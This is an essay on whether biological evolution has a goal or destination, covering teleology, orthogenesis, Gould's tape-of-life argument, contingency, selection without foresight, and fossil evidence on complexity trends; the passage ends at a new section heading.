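# Does Evolution Have a Destination? Goals, Contingency and Inevitability in the History of Life and Technology

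## What it means to say that evolution has a goal

Evolution is the change of living populations over generations. Many people see its history as progress towards a goal, from simple cells through fish, reptiles and mammals to human beings, or to intelligence. Many see the history of technology the same way, as progress from stone tools to thinking machines. Philosophers call these views teleological, from the Greek *telos* (end), because they explain a thing or a process by a goal that it serves or moves towards. Most biologists reject the idea that evolution has a fixed endpoint, but they disagree, often sharply, about how much of the outcome depended on accidents and how much would be the same if it all happened again.

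The historian of science Peter Bowler, in *Progress Unchained* (2021), traces two pictures through this history. One is a single ladder that living things (or societies) climb towards a top rung. The other is a tree that keeps branching and has no top. Fossil horses fit both pictures. *Fossil Horses, Orthogenesis, and Communicating Evolution in Museums* reproduces an early twentieth-century museum display that stacks the fossils by age, with little "eohippus" at the bottom and the modern genus *Equus* at the top. The article also shows an exhibit in Lexington, Kentucky, that still lines up the skeletons but has a branching family tree on the wall behind them.

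The same fossils can be arranged as a branching tree or as a ladder. Anyone can get a ladder from the tree by choosing one living species and tracing its ancestors back, which always gives a single line ending in that species. This works equally well for horses, people and barnacles.

### Five claims that sound alike

"Evolution has a goal" can mean at least five things:

1. Organisms and their parts have functions.
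2. Evolution shows trends.
3. Some outcomes of evolution are probable.
4. One endpoint is necessary.
5. That endpoint is good, or somebody intended it.

People who argue that evolution has a goal tend to give evidence for one of these claims and then assert the next, but each claim can be true while the next is false.

Biologists can correctly say that hearts are for pumping blood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026), many philosophers ground such statements in past natural selection: hearts exist today because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more offspring. This account also separates functions from lucky uses. Noses hold up glasses, but that isn't why we have noses. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" in 1958 for such goal-directed systems, and here it means the appearance of purpose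 that past selection leaves in organisms. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr listed the usual worries about purpose in biology, including that it requires a special life force, a mind where there is none, or causes that lie in the future. The selection account requires none of these, and it doesn't imply that evolution has a direction. If a bird species' beaks lengthened in dry decades and shortened in wet ones forever, every beak would have a function, but there would be no long-term trend.

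A trend is a lasting change in one direction in some measured quantity, whatever its cause. *Evolutionary Trends* reprints the classic example, a 1903 figure in which horses grow larger, lose toes and acquire taller grinding teeth, and adds that the real history was far more complex. Even a clean trend would not show how probable its result was, because it describes only the one history that happened, and a probability concerns what would happen over many. If a counter moves one step left or right on each of a hundred tosses of a fair coin, it will quite often spend most of the game on one side of its starting point. Somebody who saw only that game might well think the coin was biased, even though both sides were equally likely in advance.

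People who move from calling an outcome "probable" to calling it "necessary" usually do so by appealing to the amount of time available. The philosopher Ernan McMullin, in *Cosmic Purpose and the Contingency of Human Evolution*, finds this move among scientists who search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The astronomer Carl Sagan, for example, held that evolution on the right sort of planet would produce intelligence, given enough time. Arithmetic gives this reasoning some support. If an event has probability *p* in each period, independently of the others, then the chance that it has happened after *n* periods is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. An event with a one in ten chance per hundred million years has about a 65% chance of happening within a billion years, but if the chance is one in a thousand, that falls to about 1%. So "enough time" may be more time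 than any planet has. The formula also assumes that *p* stays constant, and in evolution an early event may permanently close off a route to the outcome. Even an outcome that is nearly certain to occur somewhere need not be an endpoint, since other lineages evolve in other directions and the lineage that reached it keeps changing.

Necessity, in turn, has nothing to do with merit. A marble released inside a bowl must come to rest at the bottom, but this is not an achievement. Bowler, following the historian J. B. Bury, stresses that any definition of progress requires a value judgement. He gives the example of socialists and liberals, who could not agree on which future would be an improvement. An outcome can also be intended without being necessary. McMullin considers a Creator outside time, who would not have to forecast the future from present causes and could therefore intend human beings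 even if no law of evolution guaranteed them. Biological evidence bears on functions, trends, probabilities and necessity, but not on that possibility.

### From the chain of being to the Omega Point

The idea of a ladder of life is older than any theory of evolution. Ancient and medieval thinkers arranged nature in a "great chain of being", a single series from minerals through plants and animals to humans, which in its medieval form continued through the ranks of spirits up to God. The chain described a finished creation. In the late eighteenth century, as Bowler recounts, naturalists reinterpreted it as a sequence in time, with the lower links appearing before the higher ones. Their model was the embryo, which passes through set stages towards an adult form. Fossils turned up in what looked like a similar order (fish, then reptiles, then mammals), which made it easy to infer that life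 as a whole was maturing, with humanity as the adult. Most of these naturalists believed the plan was God's. The marquis de Condorcet did without a divine plan but kept the fixed sequence of stages and applied it to human society.

Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory of 1809 turned the ladder of life into a sequence that organisms move up over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolution* (2005) uses it as the standard example of linear change from simple to complex forms. Lamarck thought that nature constantly produces the simplest organisms from non-living matter, and that each new line then rises through the same scale of organisation. On this view, humans belong to the oldest line, and today's simplest creatures belong to the newest. Lamarck also recognised adaptation to local conditions, but only as a disturbance of this regular ascent.

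The British philosopher Herbert Spencer is harder to classify. He proposed a law of evolution for the whole physical world, in which structures become more differentiated over time and new forms of integration keep appearing. McMullin rightly counts this among the progressive theories. But on Bowler's reading, Spencer saw no reason why only one route should lead to the most advanced state. The two descriptions are compatible if we distinguish a trend from an endpoint, since Spencer was emphatic about the trend and much less committed to a single path. Even so, TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy* observes that the final stage in nineteenth-century schemes of progress always seemed to be the writer's own, which for Spencer meant the British.

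Orthogenesis is the abandoned theory that an inner drive pushes lineages along a fixed line of development. Its best-known advocate, the German zoologist Theodor Eimer, wrote in 1898 that "organisms develop in definite directions without the least regard for utility". According to the UCLouvain course text *Orthogenesis and "Runaway Evolution"*, Eimer thought that the physiology of growth allows only a few kinds of variation, so natural selection can only weed out what is harmful and preserve what is already useful. The main example was the Irish elk, an extinct giant deer whose antlers reached three and a half metres across and weighed up to 40 kg. On the orthogenetic account, the deer could vary only towards bigger antlers, and these kept growing until the species died out.

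Eimer's deer evolved in a fixed direction towards a dreadful end, which shows that a necessary outcome can be far from good. Their evolution was not strictly teleological, however. O'Hara's *Supplementary Notes on Teleology and Evolution* describes a teleological history as one in which a pre-set end pulls events forward, whereas the deer were driven by growth.

Orthogenesis collapsed when early genetics found little evidence that variation is confined to particular directions, although it lasted longer among palaeontologists, who could not study variation directly. In 1974 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould re-examined the Irish elk by measuring 79 skulls and antlers. He found that larger deer had disproportionately large antlers, so selection for big bodies might have enlarged the antlers as a side effect. Gould thought it at least as likely that the antlers were useful for display and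 ritual combat, and he attributed the extinction to a changing climate.

The most complete goal-directed theory came from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. In addition to the energies that physicists measure, he posited a "psychic" or "radial" energy that steers matter towards complexity and consciousness. He described evolution as "a grand orthogenesis of everything living" and projected this trend into the far future, to an Omega Point at which consciousness would be fully real. McMullin explains that the Omega Point is a final cause, meaning that it is supposed to account for the whole course of evolution leading up to it. The theory therefore combines a trend, a necessary endpoint, the claim that this endpoint is good, and a cause that lies in the future. Its weakness is that no one has detected radial energy, and without it the theory has nothing to drive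 the trend.

### What Darwin's theory replaced

Charles Darwin's theory of 1859 starts from the ordinary facts that organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and more are born than can survive. Those whose variations suit local conditions leave more descendants. If one species meets two different environments, it will change in two directions, and the lineage splits. Species are therefore relatives with common ancestors, not separate lineages climbing in parallel as Lamarck thought, and they are fitted to particular places rather than ranked on a universal scale. Bowler points out that neither the tree in Darwin's early notebook nor the diagram in *On the Origin of Species* has a main line or a privileged direction.

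The American botanist Asa Gray tried to keep some guidance in Darwin's theory by suggesting that variation itself "has been led along certain beneficial lines". In a reply quoted by O'Hara, Darwin gave the example of fantail pigeons, which fanciers had bred by picking out birds with odd tails. He asked whether Gray would say that the tail feathers had varied in the right number and direction "in order to gratify the caprice of a few men". If not, Gray had no need to say that variation was guided in wild birds either, however well designed they looked. This argument removes the evidence for guidance, because undirected variation followed by selection already produces the look of design, but it does not prove that no guidance exists.

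Darwin was not consistent about progress. McMullin quotes a passage from the *Origin* that says selection will "inevitably lead to the gradual advancement of the organization" of most living beings, but elsewhere Darwin was much less sure. Even the most optimistic of these passages assert only a trend, which does not require an endpoint. Darwin's contemporaries disagreed about whether his theory had abolished teleology or revived it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the dispute continues. It mostly concerns functions, and both sides agree that the theory does away with any external designer's goal.

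The modern version of the theory needs a few more terms, which Blount, Lenski and Losos define in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018). *Mutation* is a change in the genetic material, and *recombination* shuffles existing variants into new combinations. *Natural selection* is the systematic difference in survival and reproduction between variants, depending on how they fit their environment. *Genetic drift* is change in the frequency of variants through luck alone. A beneficial mutation may vanish because its few carriers happen to die young, and a harmful one may spread to every member of a small population. Selection is the only systematic process among these, since the others are matters of chance, at least in the sense that no usable theory could predict the individual events.

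Biologists often picture the combined effect of selection, mutation and drift as an *adaptive landscape*. Each point is a possible genetic make-up, neighbouring points differ by few mutations, and height stands for fitness, roughly the expected number of offspring in a given environment. Selection tends to move a population uphill, while mutation and drift scatter it. On a landscape with a single smooth peak, populations end up in the same place wherever they begin. On a rugged one with many peaks, the starting point and the early steps decide which peak a population climbs, which may well be a low one. The picture has flaws, as Blount and colleagues admit. Real genetic possibilities have far too many dimensions to draw, and a change in the environment can turn a hill into a valley. But it still shows why a peak is not a goal. A population climbs because some variants reproduce more than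 others at each step, and the peak plays no part in causing this.

Darwin compared new adaptations with new inventions, as the novelist H. G. Wells did later. Bowler thinks it was no coincidence that an open-ended view of human progress emerged just as biologists were consolidating the modern theory of evolution. If there are many ways of becoming more complex, past inventions are a poor guide to what comes next.

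### Replaying the tape of life

Evolution could have no highest point and still unfold the same way every time. Gould's book *Wonderful Life* (1989) addressed this possibility with a thought experiment in which the history of life is a tape. Someone rewinds it to a distant point, such as the Cambrian seas of half a billion years ago, erases everything that came afterwards, and lets it run again. Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life* quotes the passage in which Gould describes two possible results. If every replay strongly resembles the actual history, what happened more or less had to happen. If the replays are sensible but strikingly different, it is hard to call mammals or self-conscious intelligence predictable. Gould, arguing from Cambrian fossils, expected replays to follow "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". The name for this is contingency, the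 dependence of an outcome on earlier events that could have gone otherwise.

The philosopher John Beatty, in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), noticed that Gould used "contingency" to mean two different things. One is unpredictability. Indistinguishable ancestors in indistinguishable environments may still evolve differently, because different mutations occur, or the same ones occur in a different order. Drift has a similar effect. Beatty illustrates this with a computer simulation in which two populations of 100 start with the same gene frequency and, without selection, reach different outcomes within 100 generations.

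The other is causal dependence, meaning that different starting points lead to different results even in similar environments. Neither whales nor fish have legs, which makes sense for swimmers. But whales descend from four-legged animals and still carry small remnants of a pelvis. Selection could act only on the variations that those ancestors supplied, and it has not erased the traces. In Gould's view, evolution is therefore unlike the marble, whose position at the bottom of the bowl reveals nothing about where on the side it started.

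The two senses of contingency, unpredictability and causal dependence on the past, can occur separately. If identical populations always evolved alike but populations with different ancestors never did, the outcome would depend heavily on history and not at all on chance after the starting point. A coin toss is unpredictable but does not depend on the toss before it. Beatty also combines the two senses, so that in a contingent sequence earlier states are necessary but not sufficient for the outcome. Each sense requires a different test. Biologists now test for unpredictability in laboratories by starting identical populations side by side. Testing for causal dependence requires putting populations with different histories into the same conditions.

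Gould's writing supports both readings. In one place *Wonderful Life* has the tape restart "from an identical starting point", and in another it invites the reader to alter an early event "ever so slightly". Blount and colleagues think that Gould mainly had slight alterations in mind. Beatty argues for identical starts in *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required* (2017), and has the better evidence on the central example, since Gould's "key experiment" begins with the Cambrian animals intact. *Gouldian arguments and the sources of contingency* raises a different problem, which is that Gould's argument depends on which process made the difference, not only on whether life could have turned out otherwise. Selection may still reach a similar result by another route if the accidents are mutations, but it has much less opportunity to compensate for the loss of whole groups of species regardless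 of how well adapted they were.

### Contingency, determinism and the level of detail

Contingency may sound like a denial of cause and effect. It is not, and most of it is compatible even with strict causal determinism, the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that follows. (Biologists who write about "determinism" in evolution usually mean something weaker, namely that selection makes outcomes repeatable.)

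A deterministic process can be very sensitive to where it starts. One example is a series that begins with a number between 0 and 1 and doubles it at each step, dropping the whole part if there is one. The rule involves no chance, so the same start always gives the same series. But if one series starts at 0.2 and another at 0.200001, the gap between them doubles with every step. After 19 steps it exceeds half the range, and the first series is no longer useful for predicting the second. Beatty paraphrases the meteorologist Edward Lorenz as saying that the present determines the future, but the approximate present does not approximately determine it. A deterministic history of life could be just as sensitive. Every event would have a cause, and the outcome would still depend on small things that selection did nothing to guarantee.

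Determinism does rule out a different result from a truly identical start. McMullin reports that the French biologist Jacques Monod called mutations chance events both because they arise where unrelated chains of causes happen to cross and because they are quantum events. A determinist can accept crossing chains of causes, but not quantum events that are unpredictable in principle. Beatty sides with real chance, partly because if the past fixes every event, it would take a small miracle to alter an event while keeping the same past behind it. That is a fair complaint about the thought experiment, but it matters little to the question of whether evolution has a destination. Two populations that no observer could tell apart may differ in a few molecules, and if those molecules determine what evolves, then the result was not bound to happen whenever those conditions occurred.

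How likely an outcome is depends on how specifically it is described. If a planet has a 95% chance of evolving some kind of eye, and a thousand different designs are equally likely, then any particular design has a chance of less than one in a thousand. Beatty discusses a similar pattern in the anole lizards of four Caribbean islands. Each island has a short-legged species that creeps along twigs and a longer-legged one that runs on tree trunks and the ground, but no species lives on more than one of the islands. Blount and colleagues find the same pattern in laboratory work, where repeatable outcomes are common if they are defined broadly, for example by the gene that changed rather than the exact mutation.

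So Gould could be right that *Homo sapiens* would never evolve again, even if something intelligent was likely to evolve. But Gould also claimed, in a passage McMullin quotes, that consciousness would not have evolved on Earth if a cosmic catastrophe had not killed the dinosaurs. The biochemist Christian de Duve argued against Gould in 1995 that there was strong selective pressure for more complex nervous systems throughout animal evolution. They disagree about how likely a kind of outcome was, which no thought experiment will settle.

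## Why natural selection has no foresight, and whether it still has a direction

The most familiar argument against evolution having a destination doesn't depend on the probabilities that Gould and de Duve disagreed about. Mutations do not arise because an organism needs them, and selection spreads a mutation only if its carriers are leaving more offspring than their neighbours now. A future benefit cannot make a mutation arise or spread, so it cannot cause anything to evolve.

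In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether mutations arise in response to need, using bacteria and a virus that kills them. They grew many separate cultures, each from a few cells, then exposed every culture to the virus and counted the survivors. If contact with the virus provoked resistance, each culture should have had roughly the same number of resistant cells. If resistance arose by chance beforehand, cultures where it arose early would contain many resistant descendants, while many others would have few or none. The counts varied enormously between cultures, so the mutations had come before the virus. Some mutations do happen far more often than others, and this bias can push a lineage in one direction, but it does so regardless of what would be useful.

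Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *An Alien God* (2007) gives a well-known informal version of the argument. One of its examples is the human retina, which has its light-sensitive cells behind its nerves. The nerves have to pass back through the retina to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. Other animals have independently evolved retinas that face the right way. An engineer could turn the cells round and reroute the nerves in a single redesign. But a population changes only through mutations that work in the animals carrying them, and an animal with half of the redesign would be blind and leave few offspring, however good the finished eye might have been. A longer series of small, useful steps might lead to a better retina, but nothing directs vertebrates towards it.

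Old elephants starve when they lose their last set of teeth. Yudkowsky points out that a quick death would not harm the species. But genes for a quick death would not spread, because these elephants will have no more calves either way. Evolution also isn't a single process that could have a single aim. Yudkowsky counts as many "evolutions" as there are reproducing populations. Fox genes become more or less common among foxes, and rabbit genes among rabbits, and what helps one population often harms the other.

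### Most useful mutations disappear

Even a mutation that benefits its carriers now can easily be lost by chance. In 1927 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated the probability that a single new mutation survives and spreads. If its carriers leave on average a fraction *s* more offspring than others, the probability is about 2*s*. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has only about a 2% chance of spreading.

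In a large population of constant size, an ordinary copy of a gene leaves one copy in the next generation on average, and a copy of a new mutation with advantage *s* leaves 1 + *s*. If the actual number varies according to the Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of random events, a mutation with *s* = 0.01 has a chance of e^(−1.01), or 36%, of leaving no copies in the first generation. A mutation that survives will usually have only one or two copies, each of which faces the same risk. Let *p* be the chance that the line founded by one copy never dies out. The line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring copies do, which gives 1 − *p* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*p*). When *s* is small, the solution is close to *p* = 2*s*. The risk of loss is highest while copies are few. With *s* = 0.01, once there are a thousand copies, the chance that all their lines die out is about two in a billion.

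Haldane's result allows for predictable outcomes as well as accidents. If the same mutation keeps arising, it has an even chance of spreading at least once in about 35 separate occurrences, and a 95% chance in about 150. A large population of bacteria may produce that many quickly. A mutation that occurs once in a million years has far fewer opportunities to spread, and by the time it recurs, the population or its environment may have changed so much that it no longer helps.

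Because natural selection has no foresight, a mutation's future usefulness does not improve its present chance of spreading. A new mutation might have no effect today but make a much better eye possible if another mutation arose a million generations later. In a population of *N* animals with two copies of each gene, its chance of eventually replacing the alternatives is 1/(2*N*), the same as for a new mutation that has no effect and never becomes useful. For 10,000 animals, that is one in 20,000.

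### The law of increasing functional information

Yudkowsky compares selection with water flowing downhill, which has a direction but no foresight. Evolution might have a direction too. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) makes a bold recent proposal of this kind, a new law of nature under which a quantity called functional information increases whenever many configurations of a system undergo selection for some function. The team of scientists and philosophers, which included the astrobiologist Michael Wong and the mineralogist Robert Hazen, meant the law to cover stars and minerals as well as life.

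Functional information measures how rare a given level of performance is among all possible configurations of a system. If *F* is the fraction of configurations that perform a function at least that well, the functional information in bits is *I* = −log₂ *F*. If one configuration in 1,024 performs that well, *I* is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. If all of them do, *I* is zero.

The biologist Jack Szostak introduced the idea of functional information in 2003 for biological molecules. Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) describes how he measured it. He started with many strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, isolated those that bound to a chosen target molecule, then mutated them and repeated the selection. As the best binders improved, fewer random strands could match them, so their functional information rose towards its theoretical maximum.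 For a strand of ten units, each of four possible kinds, that maximum is 20 bits, because there are about a million (4^10) possible strands.

A simple example shows why selection has this effect. If we rank 1,024 configurations by performance, with no ties, and discard the worse half in each round, the worst survivor has 1 bit after one round and 2 bits after two. After ten rounds only the best configuration remains, with 10 bits, and the increase stops. For a fixed function and a fixed set of possibilities, the law is almost just arithmetic, because selection that keeps better performers also keeps rarer ones. Further growth requires a larger set of possibilities or a higher standard of performance, and a larger set isn't always enough. If the RNA strand grows from ten units to twenty but the extra ten don't affect binding, *F* and *I* stay the same.

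Wong and colleagues argue that in nature the possibilities and the standards keep changing. For example, the oldest minerals in the cosmos comprise about 20 kinds, while Earth now has more than 5,900, many of which could form only from earlier ones. They also describe three things that selection can favour. A stable mineral persists by not decaying, a star or an organism persists by keeping a process going, and some systems persist because they keep generating new functions.

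Selection can favor novelty without foresight. If a lineage that produces many variants survives a change of climate, and one that produces few does not, later organisms will tend to produce many variants. The cause is the past change in climate. Old parts can also acquire new uses without foresight. Wong and colleagues mention feathers, which may have provided warmth and display before any animal used them to fly.

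Many of the objections concern the word "function". An RNA strand that binds very well to one molecule may be useless for binding to another, so its functional information is high for one task and close to zero for the other. Wong and colleagues accept this but reply that the measure is still objective, because a scientist can specify the function and the environment. That is a fair answer to the charge of subjectivity, but it means that an object has no single amount of functional information that could increase. Wong has illustrated the law with cocktails, according to a Carnegie Science article on Hazen and Wong's book *Time's Second Arrow* (2026). Bartenders have tried many combinations and kept the delicious ones, so the functional information of the recipes has risen. But if customers' tastes changed, the same recipe would get a different score.

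The quantity is also very hard to measure, since calculating *F* means knowing how well every possible configuration would perform. Wong and colleagues concede that this isn't currently feasible for most complex systems, and Hazen admits that nobody can do it even for a single living cell. Sara Walker, who helped develop a rival theory of complexity, told Quanta Magazine that there is no objective way to test the law. Hazen replies that nobody can calculate the exact motions of the asteroid belt either, but approximations are good enough to steer spacecraft through it. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because astronomers can check an estimated asteroid position with a telescope, but there is no independent value to check an estimate for a cell against.

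Wong and colleagues propose one test. On Saturn's moon Titan, acetylene might turn into graphene, a form of carbon that stores hydrogen. The stored hydrogen could help replenish the methane from which Titan's organic chemistry starts. NASA's *Dragonfly* mission could look for graphene there. Finding it would support the idea that chemistry can sustain itself without life, but it would not measure functional information. If the mission found no graphene, supporters of the law could explain its absence by saying that selection on Titan is weak.

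The geneticist Michael Lynch accuses the proposal's supporters of assuming that selection constantly pushes organisms toward greater complexity, and points out that parasites typically evolve simpler genomes. The biologist Jerry Coyne quotes this criticism in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025) and adds the example of tapeworms, which have lost their digestive system and many of their sense organs.

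This criticism is partly misplaced. In *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) had already denied that any agent drives nature towards a goal or that humans are better examples of evolution than other species. They also agreed that bacteria are extraordinarily successful. The original proposal allows an organism to lose some functions while the functional information of the selected function increases, so a tapeworm is not a counterexample. Its ancestors lost their own guts while becoming better at living in the guts of other animals. But if the law is compatible with both tapeworms and brains, it does not favour either as an endpoint.

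Quanta Magazine suggests that complex and intelligent life should be widespread if the law is correct, but that follows only if selection will also favour intelligence wherever life exists. The complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman, who welcomes the proposal, thinks that nobody can list in advance the functions that evolution will produce. If he is right, the law may predict that functional information will increase, but nobody could use it to predict which functions that information will serve.

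### Complexity without selection

The palaeontologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon think that complexity would tend to increase even without selection. They call this the zero-force evolutionary law, by analogy with Newton's law about how objects move when no force acts on them. In *The Missing Two-Thirds of Evolutionary Theory* (2020), they explain that things that vary independently become less alike. For example, cars that leave the factory identical look different after years of separate accidents. The result is diversity when the things are species, and complexity when they are parts of one organism. Complexity here means only the number of kinds of parts, or how much the parts differ, whether or not the differences are useful.

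In the simplest model, a reptile has ten teeth, each 20 mm long. At every step each tooth becomes 1 mm longer or shorter, with equal probability. The expected length stays at 20 mm, but the teeth become more unequal. The expected variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, equals the number of steps. After 30 steps a typical tooth is therefore about 5.5 mm longer or shorter than at the start. If complexity means difference among parts, the row has become more complex, although nothing favoured complexity.

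Brandon and McShea call this a tendency rather than a trend, because other forces can hide it. If teeth shorter than 15 mm can't pierce the animal's food, and the jaw has no room for teeth longer than 25 mm, tooth lengths will stop diverging, but they will start again if the diet changes. By comparing the actual spread with the one the random model predicts, biologists could estimate how strongly selection has favoured or opposed complexity. Brandon and McShea suspect that selection has opposed it fairly consistently.

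Wong and colleagues, by contrast, argue that selection drives the increase. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since ten mismatched teeth may be complex in structure but bad at chewing. *Evolutionary path dependence of semantic complexity* (2026) draws the same distinction between "syntactic" complexity, which concerns only structure, and complexity that has functional significance.

Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2012), in *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law*, argue that the law is either empty or false. They consider a population with two equally common versions of a gene, no selection and no mutation. Drift will eventually eliminate one version, leaving no variation within the population. McShea and Brandon answer that the lack of new variants is a constraint, and that the law applies only without constraints. But they also count mutation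 as a force, and the law applies only without forces. The law would then apply to no population, because every population either has mutation or lacks it. If mutation does not count as a force, the law applies to real populations but is false, because when mutations are very rare, drift can still be expected to reduce variation in a population that starts with both versions equally common.

The outcome also depends on where populations begin. In another example from Barrett and colleagues, one population has an average height of 3 feet 1 inch and another of 6 feet 11 inches, and selection pushes each towards an optimum chosen at random between 3 and 7 feet. The populations start 46 inches apart, but two random optima are only 16 inches apart on average, so the populations will almost certainly become more alike. These examples are a serious problem for a universal law. They are a weaker objection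 to the example of the reptile's teeth, because parts that start out identical and vary independently can only become less alike.

Lynch also thinks that complexity can increase without being useful. After a gene duplicates, each copy may lose a different part of the original gene's function, so that the organism needs both copies but works no better than before. Selection acts against the burden of the extra gene, but drift often overrides it in species with small populations. According to *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (2026), the theory of constructive neutral evolution similarly predicts that useless structures accumulate until useful ones depend on them. Other theories explain complexity by the advantages of specialised parts, and biologists have not reached a consensus.

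These random processes do not lead to any particular organism. If the tooth model runs twice, the two rows will probably be about equally varied, but the longest teeth will be in different places, because the model predicts only how much the teeth vary in length. Most of the possible rows would be useless to a reptile.

### Can a blind process serve a purpose?

The journalist Robert Wright accepts the biology, including that natural selection is blind. But in *Nonzero* (2000) and a 2016 *New York Times* essay, "Can Evolution Have a 'Higher Purpose'?", Wright argues that a blind mechanism can still be part of something with a purpose. Szostak's experiment is an example. The RNA strands had no goal, and each round kept whichever ones happened to bind, but the experiment as a whole had a goal because Szostak had chosen the target. The absence of foresight in natural selection therefore does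 not prove that evolution has no purpose. Wright thinks the purpose need not come from a god and might instead come from some other intelligence, or even from a selection process among universes.

Wright also offers some positive evidence by comparing life to an embryo, much as eighteenth-century naturalists did. An embryo becomes more organised as it grows, and biologists explain this by the natural selection that shaped its ancestors. Life as a whole has also become more organised, from cells to bodies to societies, and Wright takes this as a reason to ask whether something shaped that process too.

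Coyne objects that there is no evidence of any such purpose, and that evolution is not a march towards complexity. However, he also writes on Why Evolution Is True that most multicellular organisms are more complex than their ancestors, which complicates his second objection. Wright and Coyne therefore disagree less about what happened than about whether it is evidence of purpose.

Coyne has the better case on that question. Biologists have watched many chicken embryos develop in the same way, and they know that selection shaped that development over earlier generations. But they have only one history of life to study, and no evidence of earlier ones from which it could have inherited a plan. Even if evolution has a purpose, we can't tell what it is from its products. A chemist who found Szostak's final strands could work out the target by testing what they all bind to. But evolution's survivors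 on Earth include bacteria, tapeworms and people, and the only success they all share is that their ancestors reproduced.

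## What the fossil record shows about long-term trends

The oldest fossils are single cells. Oak trees, whales and people came much later, so the maximum complexity of organisms has risen over time. Gould's *Full House* (1996) argues that this could have happened without anything pushing lineages toward complexity. Life began near the simplest form that chemistry and physics allow, which Gould had called the "left wall" in a 1994 article for *Scientific American*. From there, lineages had plenty of room to become more complex and almost none to become simpler. If they changed at random, the maximum and average complexity would both rise, while most organisms stayed about as simple as bacteria.

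### How a random walk produces a trend

Suppose 1,000 lineages start at a complexity of zero. At each step, every lineage moves up or down by one unit with equal probability, except that a lineage at zero can only move up. After *n* steps the average is about √(2*n*/π), which is 8 units after 100 steps. About half of the lineages are then at 6 or lower, and the most common value is 2, but the highest of the thousand is usually in the thirties. Without this floor at zero, the average would have stayed near zero, because about as many lineages would have gone down as up. Nothing above the floor favours complexity, so the average rises only because lineages cannot fall below zero.

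This is a passive trend, which comes from random spread away from a lower limit, rather than a driven trend, which comes from a bias that favours one direction. In *The Pattern of Life's History* (1995), Gould proposed that the most common level of complexity has never changed, and pointed out that life consisted only of single cells for five-sixths of its history. On this view, people who see progress are looking only at the extreme tail of the distribution.

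Gould was right that a rising maximum isn't evidence of a drive towards complexity, but the same arithmetic makes it very likely that some lineages will become very complex. If the 1,000 lineages move independently, the chance that none of them is above 25 after 100 steps is less than one in 100,000, though nobody could predict which would be the most complex. Real lineages share ancestors and die out, which makes a very complex lineage less likely, and intelligence is a particular kind of complexity, not just a large amount of it. Even so, a history without any drive towards complexity could produce complex organisms nearly every time.

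### Tests for passive and driven trends

The random walk shows that a trend can arise without a push, but life may have had one anyway. *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (McShea 1996) describes two tests for this. The first looks at the simplest members of a group. If they too become more complex while the group is diversifying, the trend is probably driven. If they stay as simple as they were, the test is inconclusive, because a weak bias can leave some lineages at the minimum complexity. The second test compares ancestors with their descendants in lineages well above that minimum. If the trend is passive, about half of the changes should be decreases.

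McShea ran two tests on backbones, counting a backbone as more complex if its vertebrae differ more from one another. A fish's vertebrae are nearly alike, while a mammal's vary a great deal, so there has certainly been a trend toward complexity. Pobojewski's *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says* reports that McShea measured six dimensions of the vertebrae of about 30 modern mammals, including squirrels, giraffes and whales, and compared them with those of their ancestors. Most comparisons showed no significant change. In the few that did, the descendants were as likely to be simpler as more complex. The minimum complexity hadn't risen either, since fish still have nearly uniform backbones. Both results fit a passive trend.

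Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019) complicated this picture in *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*. They added 15 extinct relatives of mammals to 35 living species and compared seven models of how their backbones evolved. The best model had two jumps, each to a new typical level of complexity, while a random walk and a steady upward trend both fitted badly. The first and larger jump came with the cynodonts, the group of mammal-like animals from which mammals descend, and the second came within the mammals. Jones and colleagues suspect that the first was related to the cynodonts' greater stamina. If the two-jump model is right, McShea found no bias partly because a comparison among mammals starts after the biggest change. Fifteen fossil backbones is a small sample, but complete ones are rare.

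Evidence from living mammals is also mixed. In a reconstructed family tree of 1,136 species, complexity increased more often than it decreased, based on the number of vertebrae in each region of the back. However, passive processes still seem to account for most of the overall pattern. The ancestors' traits were estimated from living animals, and such estimates are least reliable when there really has been a trend.

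Evidence from other body parts is inconclusive. Among aquatic arthropods (the group that includes crabs and trilobites), the minimum number of different kinds of leg rose for a while, which suggests a driven trend, but the average and maximum levelled off about halfway through the group's history. In 1996, McShea expressed "an emphatic agnosticism" about whether animals in general have become more complex. He also knew of no reliable evidence that humans are especially complex overall. The human brain probably is, but so are the branching tentacles of some marine worms, and there is no common scale for comparing the two.

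The biologist John Maynard Smith was less willing to give up on progress. In a 1992 review of Gould's *Wonderful Life* for The New York Review of Books, he listed the most complex things alive at successive times: replicating molecules, bacteria, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, multicellular bodies, animal societies and language. He thought the series could have happened only in this order, and that each stage passed more information to the next generation. McShea objects that later versions of this list apply no consistent standard of complexity except closeness to humans. That objection seems right for the list as a whole, but it hardly applies to the first few steps, where cells with a nucleus formed from unions of simpler cells and bodies formed from many cells. If rare jumps like these increase complexity more often than they reduce it, the trend across all of life is driven,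 even if complexity in most lineages changes at random most of the time.

### Marine animals grew larger than drift predicts

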